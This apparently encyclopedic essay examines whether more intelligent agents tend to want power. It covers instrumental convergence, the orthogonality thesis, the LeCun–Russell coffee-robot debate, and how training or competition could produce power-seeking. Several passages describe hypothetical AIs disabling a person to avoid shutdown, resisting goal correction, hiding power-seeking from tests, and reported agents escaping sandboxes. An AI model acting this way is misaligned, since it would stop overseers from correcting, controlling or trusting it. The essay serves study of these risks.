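# Intelligence and the desire for power, and what power means for non-human agents

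## What the question asks

The question is whether more intelligent agents tend to want more power. People have long asked this about humans, and more recently about machines. An agent here is anything that has goals and beliefs and acts in whatever way it expects to serve those goals. People are agents, as are many current AI systems and, arguably, crows and companies. Psychologists and biologists study ambition and rank in people and animals. Philosophers and AI researchers began to study the question seriously for machines after 2008, when Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless their designers counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the argument its best-known form. If intelligence brings a desire for power, people who build machines more intelligent than themselves are building rivals.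 Otherwise, much of the worry about AI takeover needs a different justification.

### Four claims in one

"Intelligent agents want power" can mean at least four things. Take an election for a seat on a town council.

- One candidate likes being in charge, and would want the seat even if the council never decided anything that mattered. She wants power for its own sake.
- Another wants a bridge over the river, and runs because the council decides about bridges. Promise him the bridge and he stays at home. He wants power as a means.
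- A third has no appetite for the job and no project, but her party asked her and she is loyal. Her campaign looks just like the other two. She behaves so as to gain power, whatever she wants.
- Somebody wins. It may be the keenest candidate, or it may be the one whose uncle owns the newspaper. That person obtains power.

Any of these can hold without the others. An agent can want power but be too timid to seek it. It can also end up with power it never sought, as an adviser does when people hand over decisions because the advice is good. "Power-seeking", the usual term in writing about AI, describes the behaviour without specifying the motive.

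Public argument often mixes these claims. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in 2023 that "intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate", as Business Insider reported. This is a claim about wanting power. But part of his support for it, in a social media post that The Decoder summarised, was that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. That observation concerns who obtains power, and it is equally consistent with very intelligent employees wanting power but failing to get it.

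The difference between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means is just as easy to miss. Bostrom objects to Omohundro's word "drive" for this reason. Nobody would say that a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet most people file one, because not filing causes trouble for nearly everything else they care about. An agent could likewise pursue power without enjoying it or wanting it for its own sake. So evidence that a machine lacks anything like a human lust for power would count against the first council candidate as a model for it, but not against the man with the bridge.

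### Intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whatever the ends. An agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on a beach is highly intelligent in this sense if it finds very good ways to count them. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter similarly define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The range matters because a program that plays superb chess and can do nothing else is skilled in only one environment.

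An IQ test measures something different from intelligence in Bostrom's sense. It compares a person's answers to a set of puzzles with those of other people the same age, and sets the average score at 100. The score is a rank among humans, and "cognitive ability" is a safer name for it than "intelligence". It has no obvious meaning for an octopus or a language model, and even among people it can differ from skill at getting what one wants. A finding that high scorers want office no more than low scorers do is therefore some evidence about intelligence in Bostrom's sense, but it is indirect and comes from only one species.

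How a definition of intelligence treats limited resources affects how intelligence relates to power. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses Legg and Hutter's definition alongside that of the AI researcher Pei Wang, who ties intelligence to adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), call a clause about limited resources either superfluous or wrong, because only performance counts. On their view, an agent that performs better after acquiring more computing hardware has become more intelligent. Some of the link between intelligence and power would then exist because resources increase intelligence, with no desire involved.

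Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for existential risk from AI relies on two notions of intelligence. The prediction that people will lose control requires "general" intelligence, they say, while the claim that any goal is possible requires only "instrumental" intelligence. If they are right, an argument that switches between the two proves less than it seems to. Most of the dispute about power concerns instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding means to ends.

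### Goals, utility and reward

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. If a man seeks a council seat to get a bridge built, the seat is an instrumental goal and the bridge is a final one, at least compared with the seat. A goal can also be both. Most people seem to value their own survival for its own sake, and they also need to be alive to do anything else. Bostrom argues that even if a designer didn't make survival a final goal for an artificial agent, the agent would still have an instrumental reason to survive under a fairly wide range of conditions.

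Most of the formal work describes final goals with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. An option's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is, and an expected-utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest average. Suppose such an agent gives coffee 1, tea 0.6 and no drink 0. A café with a 50% chance of having coffee, and otherwise nothing, is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A café that certainly has tea is worth 0.6, so the agent goes there. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that this framework allows any final goals, since any ranking of outcomes will do. He also grants that expected-utility maximisation is a substantive assumption about how agents choose, and that real AI systems may not fit it well.

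Researchers who train agents by trial and error more often work with rewards. A reward is a number the agent collects along the way, such as one point for each crumb a cleaning robot picks up. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which each action moves the agent from one state to another, perhaps with some element of chance, and what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. The cleaning robot, for example, might move between the kitchen, the hall and its charging dock. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per move, a point two moves away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 now.

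An AI system can learn to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent whose trainers rewarded it for opening chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests, even though keys had only been a means of opening them. So even someone who knows what an AI system was rewarded for cannot be certain what it will pursue, including whether it will seek power.

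### Power

A working definition of power is the ability to influence events or the behaviour of others. A hermit with a well-stocked workshop has the first ability without the second, since he can do many things but has no power over anyone. "Dominance", the word LeCun favours, is narrower than either. In the study of people and animals, it means a disposition to gain rank or control over others.

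Tarsney uses a broad definition, counting survival, resources, information and better thinking as forms of power or ways to get it, because each increases an agent's ability to achieve its goals. That makes power sound like intelligence, which Legg and Hutter also explain in terms of the ability to achieve goals. But intelligence belongs to the agent, while power also depends on the agent's position. A dull king, for example, can have far more power than a genius in a locked cell.

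Beyond this, the meaning of "power" is disputed. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), define it as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Thorstad replies that seeking power in that sense is compatible with a selfless desire to benefit humanity, and complains that few versions of the argument for AI risk discuss the notion at any length. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), on people who take guidance from an AI adviser, rejects any measure that averages over many possible goals, because the person being advised has only one set of goals. It also requires that people with power steer outcomes rather than benefit from luck, so a passenger whose ship happens to be heading for the right port has no power over its course.

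### Possible, likely and correlated

The word "independent" can also cause confusion about the question. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The 2016 paper *Mammalian Value Systems* quotes a version in which intelligence and final goals are "independent variables", and Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, also explains the thesis as a claim that the two are independent of each other. In statistics, independence is a much stronger claim, because it means that knowing how intelligent an agent is would not help you predict what it wants.

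Imagine 100 agents, half of them highly intelligent and half less so.

| | Seek power | Do not seek power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Less intelligent | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Every combination occurs. There are brilliant agents with no interest in power and dim ones that chase it, so nobody could say that intelligence rules either kind of behaviour in or out. But 60% of the more intelligent agents seek power, against 20% of the rest. The usual measure of correlation for a table like this multiplies the two cells on one diagonal, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

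(30 × 40 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60) = 1,000 / 2,449 ≈ 0.41

That is a substantial correlation on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means none. It would be 0 if the two groups had the same share of power-seekers, 20 out of 50 in each.

In statistics, two variables can be uncorrelated without being independent. If the desire for power peaked at middling intelligence and fell evenly on both sides, the correlation would be zero, but intelligence would still predict the desire fairly well. (This cannot happen in a two-by-two table, where each variable has only two values.) A correlation also does not show what causes what, since fierce competition during training might make agents both more intelligent and keener on power.

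Sasha Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accuses many people concerned about AI of defending the weak claim that strange combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible, then drawing conclusions from the strong claim that the two are unrelated. Cooper also ran two polls on what the orthogonality thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose "no relationship" or an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about mere possibility. The samples are tiny, and Cooper concedes that some people may have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication". Bostrom's own text supports the weak reading. He writes in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not make any particular combination easy to build. He also thinks that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier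 to make than one with humanlike values. As Cooper notices, this is already a claim that some combinations are likelier than others. Jessica Taylor argues more generally in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that an agent may exist, in the mathematical sense, for every pairing of intelligence and goals, while some pairings are far more natural than the rest.

How likely intelligence is to come with a desire for power depends on which agents one counts, so people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes just considering different groups of agents.

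Bostrom's population is all possible minds, among which humans form a small, tight cluster. Even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in it. Nobody can survey this population, so any correlation in it depends on how we choose to weight each kind of mind. Tarsney treats an unknown agent's goals as if they were picked at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, to represent ignorance about those goals rather than to estimate how common they are.

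We can look for a correlation between intelligence and the desire for power among living creatures, but they share an evolutionary history. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, suggest that people associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence was key to social dominance among our primate ancestors. A correlation among living creatures might therefore be a fact about primates, and it need not hold for anything that did not evolve.

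Among AI systems that people build, the correlation also depends on which ones developers keep. Suppose developers test the 100 agents in the table and scrap 25 of the 30 intelligent power-seekers, but keep all the less intelligent agents because they seem harmless. Five of the remaining 25 intelligent agents seek power, or 20%, the same share as among the less intelligent. The correlation has dropped from 0.41 to zero, though no agent has changed what it wants. If developers instead scrapped the timid agents because bold ones sell better, they would raise the correlation. Agents can also distort the measurement by hiding their desire for power. If 20 of the 30 intelligent power-seekers in the original 100 hid it during the tests, the developers would see 10 power-seekers in each group of 50 and measure a correlation of zero, while the true figure was still 0.41.

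### Where the views divide

There are three competing views about what to expect. LeCun and Zador think the desire for power depends on an agent's origin. It evolved in some animals, and a machine will lack it unless people put it there. Bostrom and Omohundro think origin matters less than this suggests, because power, or the things that make it up, helps with almost any goal, and a clever enough agent will notice. Thorstad and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow reply that even if something is useful to an agent, the agent may not be likely to pursue it, let alone regardless of the consequences. They disagree about whether intelligence limits what an agent can want, how to define and measure power in something that is not a person, what the theorems about power-seeking prove, and how to interpret the behaviour of people, animals and present AI systems.

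## The view that the desire for power comes from an agent's origin, not its intelligence

### The evolutionary argument

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued for this view in Scientific American in September 2019. Like Bostrom, they see intelligence as a means of reaching a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection. Animals that strove to survive and breed left descendants, which is why even very simple organisms have survival instincts. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank, but LeCun and Zador argue that it doesn't create a drive to dominate, just as horns help a ram win fights but don't give it a reason to fight.

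*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how natural selection built goals into animals. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself from food and energy, or it dies. Organisms therefore evolved internal checks that reject a bad option before it can kill them, as when an animal spits out a bitter berry that might be poisonous. They also competed for limited resources, so they evolved a drive to acquire them and keep others away. Heylighen says this drive led to pecking orders in social animals and to human competition for wealth, power and status. An AI model has no comparable stake in its own survival. Heylighen says that if the electricity failed, the model would just stop and would do nothing to restore it.

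LeCun and Zador argue that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. They cite elephants and orangutans as evidence that intelligent animals do not all seek rank. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them.

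The comparison between male and female elephants is the best part of this argument. The sexes presumably differ little in intelligence but a lot in their desire for rank, so intelligence is not enough to produce that desire. Intelligence could still strengthen an existing desire for rank, or make an animal better at satisfying it. LeCun and Zador's examples can't rule out either possibility, because they chose only two species and chose them to make a point.

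### LeCun's later position

LeCun put the view more strongly in a social media post, which The Decoder covered in *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*. He called equating intelligence with dominance the main fallacy in the debate about existential risk from AI. He had no doubt that AI would eventually surpass humans in every domain, but thought humans would remain the "apex species", meaning the one that sets the agenda. He expected AI to be like the staff of political leaders, who are often smarter than their leader but mostly do not want the leader's job.

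In another post, which Futurism quoted, LeCun wrote that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". This goes well beyond the 2019 article's claim that a machine has no drive to dominate unless something supplies one, because it implies that engineers know how to install the opposite drive. An assistant with a drive to submit would also help a would-be dictator take power if he were the one it submitted to, whatever it wanted for itself.

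By 2026 LeCun had left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun replied that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he called AI takeover science fiction in Seoul on 12 October. He said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly. In November a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, declared that superintelligence was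 arriving. *La superintelligence est en train d'arriver* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports LeCun's response that an AI that still can't drive is an odd sort of superintelligence.

These are mostly reasons to think that AI systems cannot take power, or that competent engineers can stop them, and they have little to do with what the systems want. LeCun himself expects machines to overtake people in every domain, so their present limitations can reassure him only for a while, and in the long run his case still depends on their motives. His account of the Hugging Face break-in, if correct, is evidence against a lust for power, but it still means that agents broke into another company's systems because doing so served their task.

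### Whether evolution is the only source

LeCun and Zador argue that AI systems have no survival instinct because animals got theirs from natural selection, which AI systems did not go through. This argument works only if natural selection alone can produce such an instinct. Their own examples suggest otherwise, since they list flight as an adaptation similar to intelligence, and aircraft fly without having evolved. Intelligence also evolved in animals, and machines now have a good deal of it.

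One reply is that engineers worked for decades to achieve flight and machine intelligence, whereas hardly anyone is trying to build an ambitious machine. Heylighen goes further, arguing that nothing in the selective pressures or learning algorithms behind AI would induce a desire for power. Developers keep the systems that please users, so he thinks this selection favours submissiveness.

This is a good answer to films in which a computer decides to rule the world simply because it has become clever enough. It is less convincing about side effects of training. Heylighen himself discusses sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users and agree with them, which has encouraged some vulnerable people in their delusions. Few developers intended to build a chatbot that flatters, but they rewarded answers that people liked, and people like flattery. If training can produce sycophancy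 unintentionally, we can't rule out ambition just because no developer intended it.

The evolutionary argument also does not cover an agent that does not want power for its own sake but needs it to achieve something else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this objection with LeCun in 2019.

### How training could supply the desire

Even if the desire for power depends on an agent's origin, AI systems could still acquire it from their training. Developers usually train a language model to imitate human text, then to play a particular character, and then to succeed at tasks. Each step could instil a desire for power as an end in itself.

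**Imitation.** A language model first learns to predict the next word in billions of texts that people wrote. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more probable. To predict the next line of Macbeth, or of an email from a manager who wants a promotion, the model needs some grasp of what an ambitious person would do next. This ability to imitate ambition becomes something like a desire if the model acts ambitiously across many situations without being asked to.

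Heylighen agrees that models pick up human values in this way and calls these values "acquired preferences", but he expects the result to be mostly benign because authors tend to write what their readers find morally acceptable. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce a condemnation. He also thinks the texts that models learn from are highly unlikely to include plans for overthrowing an elected government.

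That last claim is hard to accept. The same paper describes history as full of coups, poisonings and conspiracies, and historians have written about them at length. A book that condemns a coup can still explain how the plotters did it. Heylighen is right that in an ordinary conversation, a model is more likely to continue with condemnation. But he also explains that a model produces words that fit the context, and in a story about a usurper, the most plausible continuation may be a plot.

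The training text also includes fiction about AI. LeCun and Zador mention HAL, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew, and Skynet, the defence system in *The Terminator* that starts a nuclear war. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter argues that we learn more about ourselves than about language models from such stories. She begins with one that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television. In Harari's version, OpenAI's GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle designed to keep out bots, so it hired a human online and claimed to have a vision impairment. Gefter calls this account "wildly misleading" and points to the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment.

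Her complaint supports LeCun and Zador, since people do seem quick to see their own ambitions in machines. But language models learn from what people write. A model that answers as "an AI" can draw on decades of stories in which AIs want to survive and rule. Even if those stories were wrong about the machines of their day, they may make later machines a little more like the AIs they describe. Only tests on models can show how large this effect is.

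After learning to imitate text, a model can continue a passage in almost any voice. Developers then train it to answer in one voice, usually that of a helpful assistant. According to the idea of persona selection, this training mostly selects a character that the model has already learned to imitate, instead of building one from nothing.

If so, training a model to have one trait may also give it others. If developers reward answers that sound confident and relentless, the model may come to resemble the confident, relentless people in human writing, many of whom like to be in charge. The same mechanism could also support LeCun's view, because human writing contains plenty of brilliant, loyal deputies who don't want the top job. Developers who want a model like the deputy have to check whether they have one, and politeness is poor evidence because ambitious people can be polite too.

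**Reinforcement.** Developers also let a model attempt tasks and strengthen whatever it did when it succeeded. Imagine an office agent that obtains extra permissions on the company's computers in 40% of its practice tasks. It succeeds in 80% of those tasks and in 50% of the rest, so its overall success rate is

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%.

A common training method compares each attempt's score with the agent's average. Attempts score 18 points above the average with extra permissions and 12 points below it without them. Training will therefore push the agent to obtain extra permissions more often, regardless of why they helped.

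This training could produce an agent that asks for permissions when a task requires them, or one that wants permissions for their own sake. The two may score equally well on the practice tasks and differ only later, on a task where permissions are useless. The second agent would resemble Thorstad's key collector. Developers who anticipate this problem can make it less likely by including practice tasks in which the agent loses points for requesting permissions it doesn't need.

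Alexander Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, makes an argument of this kind in a 2024 post on why AI might seek "power for power's sake". He assumes that people will want AI systems that complete tasks autonomously and reliably. He argues that training will then reinforce the behaviours that complete tasks reliably, and that those behaviours will generalise to new situations. If gaining power is one of those behaviours, it can generalise too.

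Someone could object that a reinforced behaviour is only a habit. An agent that always clicks the same "request access" button does not want power in any interesting sense. We would have better reason to say it wanted power if it found new routes to access after the button disappeared, and kept looking for them even when it could already finish its task.

But animals seem to have acquired the real desire for power by a similar process. Rank helped their ancestors breed, and those that wanted rank got more of it. A chimpanzee can want rank without knowing that it leads to offspring. So in LeCun and Zador's own explanation of dominance in animals, something useful came to be wanted for its own sake. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as a more efficient form of the trial and error that underlies evolution, which makes his claim that nothing in the learning algorithms could induce a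 desire for power look too strong.

Whether training makes a system want power depends largely on which tasks the developers reward. Power is not much help to a chatbot rewarded for pleasing someone in a short conversation, but it may help a great deal in a long task that involves money, passwords and other agents. Developers who move from training on short conversations to training on long tasks could make their systems both more capable and more eager for power, without the intelligence causing the desire.

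### A bid for power that cannot succeed

Arguments about AI takeover usually assume an agent that seeks power for good strategic reasons and has some chance of getting it. *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) considers a less rational agent. Taylor thinks persona selection and reinforcement learning can give models a tendency to seek power, but not as a means to anything else. He adds that AI systems have "jagged" intelligence, performing very well on self-contained tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, but judging poorly whether a particular action would advance a broader plan.

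Such a model could carry out a dangerous step in a plan that has no plausible chance of working. For example, it might break into an electricity company's network as the first step in a takeover, causing a blackout even though the takeover would fail. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from rational power-seeking. He therefore wants more attention to "option control", which means limiting what AI systems are able to do instead of relying only on their motivations.

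On his argument, a better planner with the same desire for power would recognise a hopeless plan and drop it, or wait. Attempts to gain power might therefore become rarer as planning improves, then more common again once agents are capable enough to succeed. In that case, a clumsy attempt by today's model would be a poor guide to what a more intelligent model will do. Good behaviour would also be a poor guide if the model could tell that an attempt would fail. Taylor illustrates the danger with three scenarios, but they don't show how often training produces the desire for power.

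### Competition among AI systems

LeCun and Zador find it reassuring that AI systems did not go through natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that they are likely to go through it in the future. Natural selection needs a population whose members vary, pass on their features and differ in how well they spread. Companies can create these conditions by giving agents different goals and limits, copying the designs that do well and dropping the others.

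Hendrycks compares an agent under the rule "don't break the law" with one under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has more options, so it will do better whenever it could gain from an undetected crime. Agents that gain influence, or persuade people not to switch them off, will also tend to last longer. Selfish agents can spread this way even if businesses and armies don't want them, as long as those organizations keep choosing whatever works best. Because developers can copy and modify software quickly, many generations could pass in minutes.

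Whether unscrupulous agents take over depends on whether people remove them faster than their bad behaviour helps them spread. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose that 1% of agents are unscrupulous, and that their success makes their numbers grow 10% faster than other agents' in each generation. They will be the majority after 49 generations. If customers catch and scrap 10% of them in each generation, their numbers relative to the others change by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 per generation, and they slowly die out. If customers catch only 5%, the factor is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and the unscrupulous agents still become the majority, after 105 generations.

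The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Wild animals evolved without anyone directing the process, but AI developers can look ahead and choose the traits they want, which makes AI development more like domestication. In the Foresight Institute talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry gives the example of dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. People could likewise select AI systems for helpfulness and non-aggression. He thinks AI systems are unlikely to become selfish or power-hungry even in a highly competitive race.

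Customers have a strong reason to get rid of an agent that cheats them, so Boudry and Friederich are right that market competition need not reward selfishness. But breeders can select only for traits they can observe, and an intelligent AI system might be much better than a dog at faking a good temperament. People have also bred dogs to guard and fight, and an army might similarly want an agent that obeys its commanders and is ruthless towards everyone else. Such an agent would seek power without being selfish.

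Boudry accepts that domestication has limits. A summary of his argument on the website Human Progress includes a warning against creating AI systems that evolve in uncontrolled, competitive environments. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes that Darwinian selection works as well in computers as in living things. He and Hendrycks therefore agree about what unsupervised selection would do, but not about whether people will keep supervising. Hendrycks expects companies to cut back their checks as months pass without a problem, because oversight costs money and their competitors are doing without it. Boudry expects people to keep control of the selection. He is even more skeptical of the idea that intelligent agents will seek power as a means to their other goals, because he thinks it depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

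## The view that power is a means to almost any goal

Omohundro and Bostrom think that nearly every intelligent agent has a reason to seek power, whatever its goal, just as someone who wants a bridge built has a reason to run for council.

### The chess robot

Omohundro presented the argument in a ten-minute talk at an AI conference in Memphis in March 2008. An earlier speaker had discussed military robots and suggested that some listeners might have preferred chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could do harm (Omohundro, 2009, published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*).

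Suppose a robot wants only to play chess. If someone turns it off, it will play no more games, so it has a reason to stop them. If it improves its algorithms, it will play better in every later game. Omohundro (2013) adds in *Rational agents have universal drives* that money would help too, because it pays for chess books and tutors, and that the robot might rob a bank to get it. The robot would even resist an owner who tried to make it play checkers as well, since that would mean less chess. Omohundro attributes the danger to the robot's utility function, which gives murder no negative value and so leaves it as one more way to protect the robot's games. He wants designers to give machines cooperative goals, and societies to support those goals with laws and enforcement.

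Omohundro reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew understands the argument and can explain it to friends, though adults in his early audiences stood up red-faced and screaming. The logic is simple, but it applies only to a fairly sophisticated robot, which must know that it runs on a machine with an off switch, foresee that someone may use the switch, and care about games it has not yet played. An ordinary chess program does none of this, because it searches only through moves on a board and does not represent its own power supply.

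Omohundro had more advanced systems in mind, and he expected them to become almost perfectly rational by repairing their own flaws. In his example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis wastes its fuel driving in circles. Bostrom gives less weight to the pressure to repair such flaws, because an agent with slightly inconsistent beliefs loses little unless it meets someone clever enough to bet against them. Tarsney also doubts that avoiding such losses would turn every capable agent into an expected-utility maximiser.

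### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

Bostrom turned the chess robot into a general thesis, which he called instrumental convergence. Certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. (Thorstad disputes the "therefore".) Bostrom lists five such things, with a reason for each and some exceptions:

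- Survival. An agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more for it by still being there. Software that can copy itself may care little about any one copy.
- Keeping its present goals. An agent that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if it stops wanting them tomorrow. But if other agents can inspect its goals, it might gain their trust by adopting a genuine commitment to keep its promises.
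- Better thinking. Better decisions help with any aim, unless the improvement costs more than it brings in. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for life, and then digests part of its own brain.
- Better technology. This gets more of what the agent wants out of the same materials, though the agent also has to develop the technology and learn to use it.
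- Resources. Matter, energy and computing time can go into almost any project, including backups and defences for whatever the agent already has.

The list does not include "power". As Tarsney notes, the concept plays little explicit role in Omohundro's or Bostrom's papers, and later writers made it the heading for the whole group. This heading can make the argument seem to prove more than it does. A robot can want electricity and spare parts without wanting to govern anyone. To conclude that it would seek power-over as well as power-to, we also have to assume that other agents stand in its way or have something it could use. Bostrom thinks people might well stand in its way and would certainly have something it could use, since our bodies are made of usable matter.

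His boldest conclusion is that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi might try to acquire unlimited resources. He limits this claim to a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can expand into space using very few resources. He says that an agent without such technology, or one surrounded by equally strong competitors, may often find that more resources aren't worth what it takes to acquire them.

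### The coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun shared his and Zador's Scientific American article on Facebook. A commenter objected that power and survival would help an AI with almost any goal, such as making money on the stock market. Russell then gave a simpler example. The thread is available as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

Russell described a Markov decision process in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell wrote that the robot would press the button however small the chance of being switched off, with "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions".

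Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and there is a 2% chance that the person will switch it off before it finishes. The robot can expect 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 if it leaves the person alone, and 1 if it disables the person first. A penalty of 0.05 for disabling people outweighs this gain of 0.02. But the same penalty is too small for a robot whose task is worth 100, because at the same 2% risk it gains 2 by disabling the person.

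| | Leave the person alone | Disable the person | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task worth 1, no penalty | 0.98 | 1 | Disable |
| Task worth 1, penalty 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 | Leave alone |
| Task worth 100, penalty 0.05 | 98 | 99.95 | Disable |

The robot disables the person whenever the chance of being switched off, multiplied by the value of the task, exceeds the penalty. With a 2% chance and a penalty of 0.05, the robot disables the person if the task is worth more than 2.5.

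Russell said the robot would "necessarily" press the button, but that assumes pressing it has no drawback. If pressing it takes a move, and each move of delay reduces the value of the coffee by 10%, disabling the person yields only 0.9 of the coffee's full value and the robot does better to hurry.

### LeCun's safeguards

LeCun replied that people smart enough to build a superintelligent machine would not be stupid enough to leave out "safeguard terms", meaning penalties like the 0.05. He said they would also include a way to add new terms when something unforeseen went wrong. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true but gives no reason to expect anyone to build such cars.

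This defence differs from the evolutionary one in his article. On Facebook he effectively accepted that an objective alone could lead to dangerous behaviour, and relied on designers to prevent it, just as carmakers fit brakes because cars would otherwise keep rolling.

The table shows one way a safeguard can fail: the penalty can be too small. Designers could raise it to a million, but then even a one-in-a-million risk of disabling someone by accident would cancel the whole value of the coffee, and the robot might refuse to carry a hot cup past anybody. A penalty also covers only what the designers thought of. If the robot can lock the kitchen door so that nobody reaches the switch, it gets its full point without disabling anyone.

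LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. Bostrom had considered a similar case in 2012, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use more resources to check its count repeatedly. But the chance of a mistake is only a very weak reason to keep going. If the robot is 99.9% sure that the coffee arrived, staying on to check is worth at most 0.001 of the value of delivering it, and almost any penalty would outweigh that. LeCun's point therefore works well for short errands but less well for a job with no natural end, such as keeping an office supplied with coffee.

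He also argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would seek dominance. But orangutans live mostly alone and have little to gain from ruling others, so instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect them to try.

### Retaliation, and objectives that go wrong

Zador questioned whether disabling the person was the best plan. Unless the robot is all-powerful, people may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. If disabling someone brings a 10% chance that others will destroy the robot before it finishes, its expected reward is only 0.9, so it should leave the person alone. Without a penalty, disabling the person is the better plan only when the risk of retaliation is smaller than the 2% risk that disabling them removes. Zador compared the killer robot to someone who solves x + y = 4 with 642 and −638, a correct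 but unnatural answer.

Russell replied that he had described a particular model, and that pressing the button was optimal in it. He was right about the mathematics, but Zador was asking how much the model resembles the world. Zador's objection works well for a robot that people can easily punish, but less well for one that is better than people at avoiding punishment. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

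The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that don't share our values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell wrote, citing social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because Facebook had chosen the wrong objective for a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as normal engineering, in which people notice bad side effects and correct them.

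Both descriptions fit the Facebook case. The correction was possible because the software had no way to resist it. Bostrom's second item, keeping one's present goals, gives a capable agent a reason to resist the kind of correction that LeCun was counting on. LeCun's answer was that engineers can change a machine's objective directly, which they can't do with a person. This is an advantage as long as the machine can't hide its objective or block the change.

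Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, thought the two sides disagreed about whether people can deal with mismatches between what they want and what the machine's objective rewards. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, and Russell was not when humanity's survival was at stake. LeCun described the disagreement similarly. He agreed that nobody can predict everything a fixed objective will lead to, but saw little risk of accidentally building a system that was badly designed, impossible to correct and powerful enough to threaten humanity.

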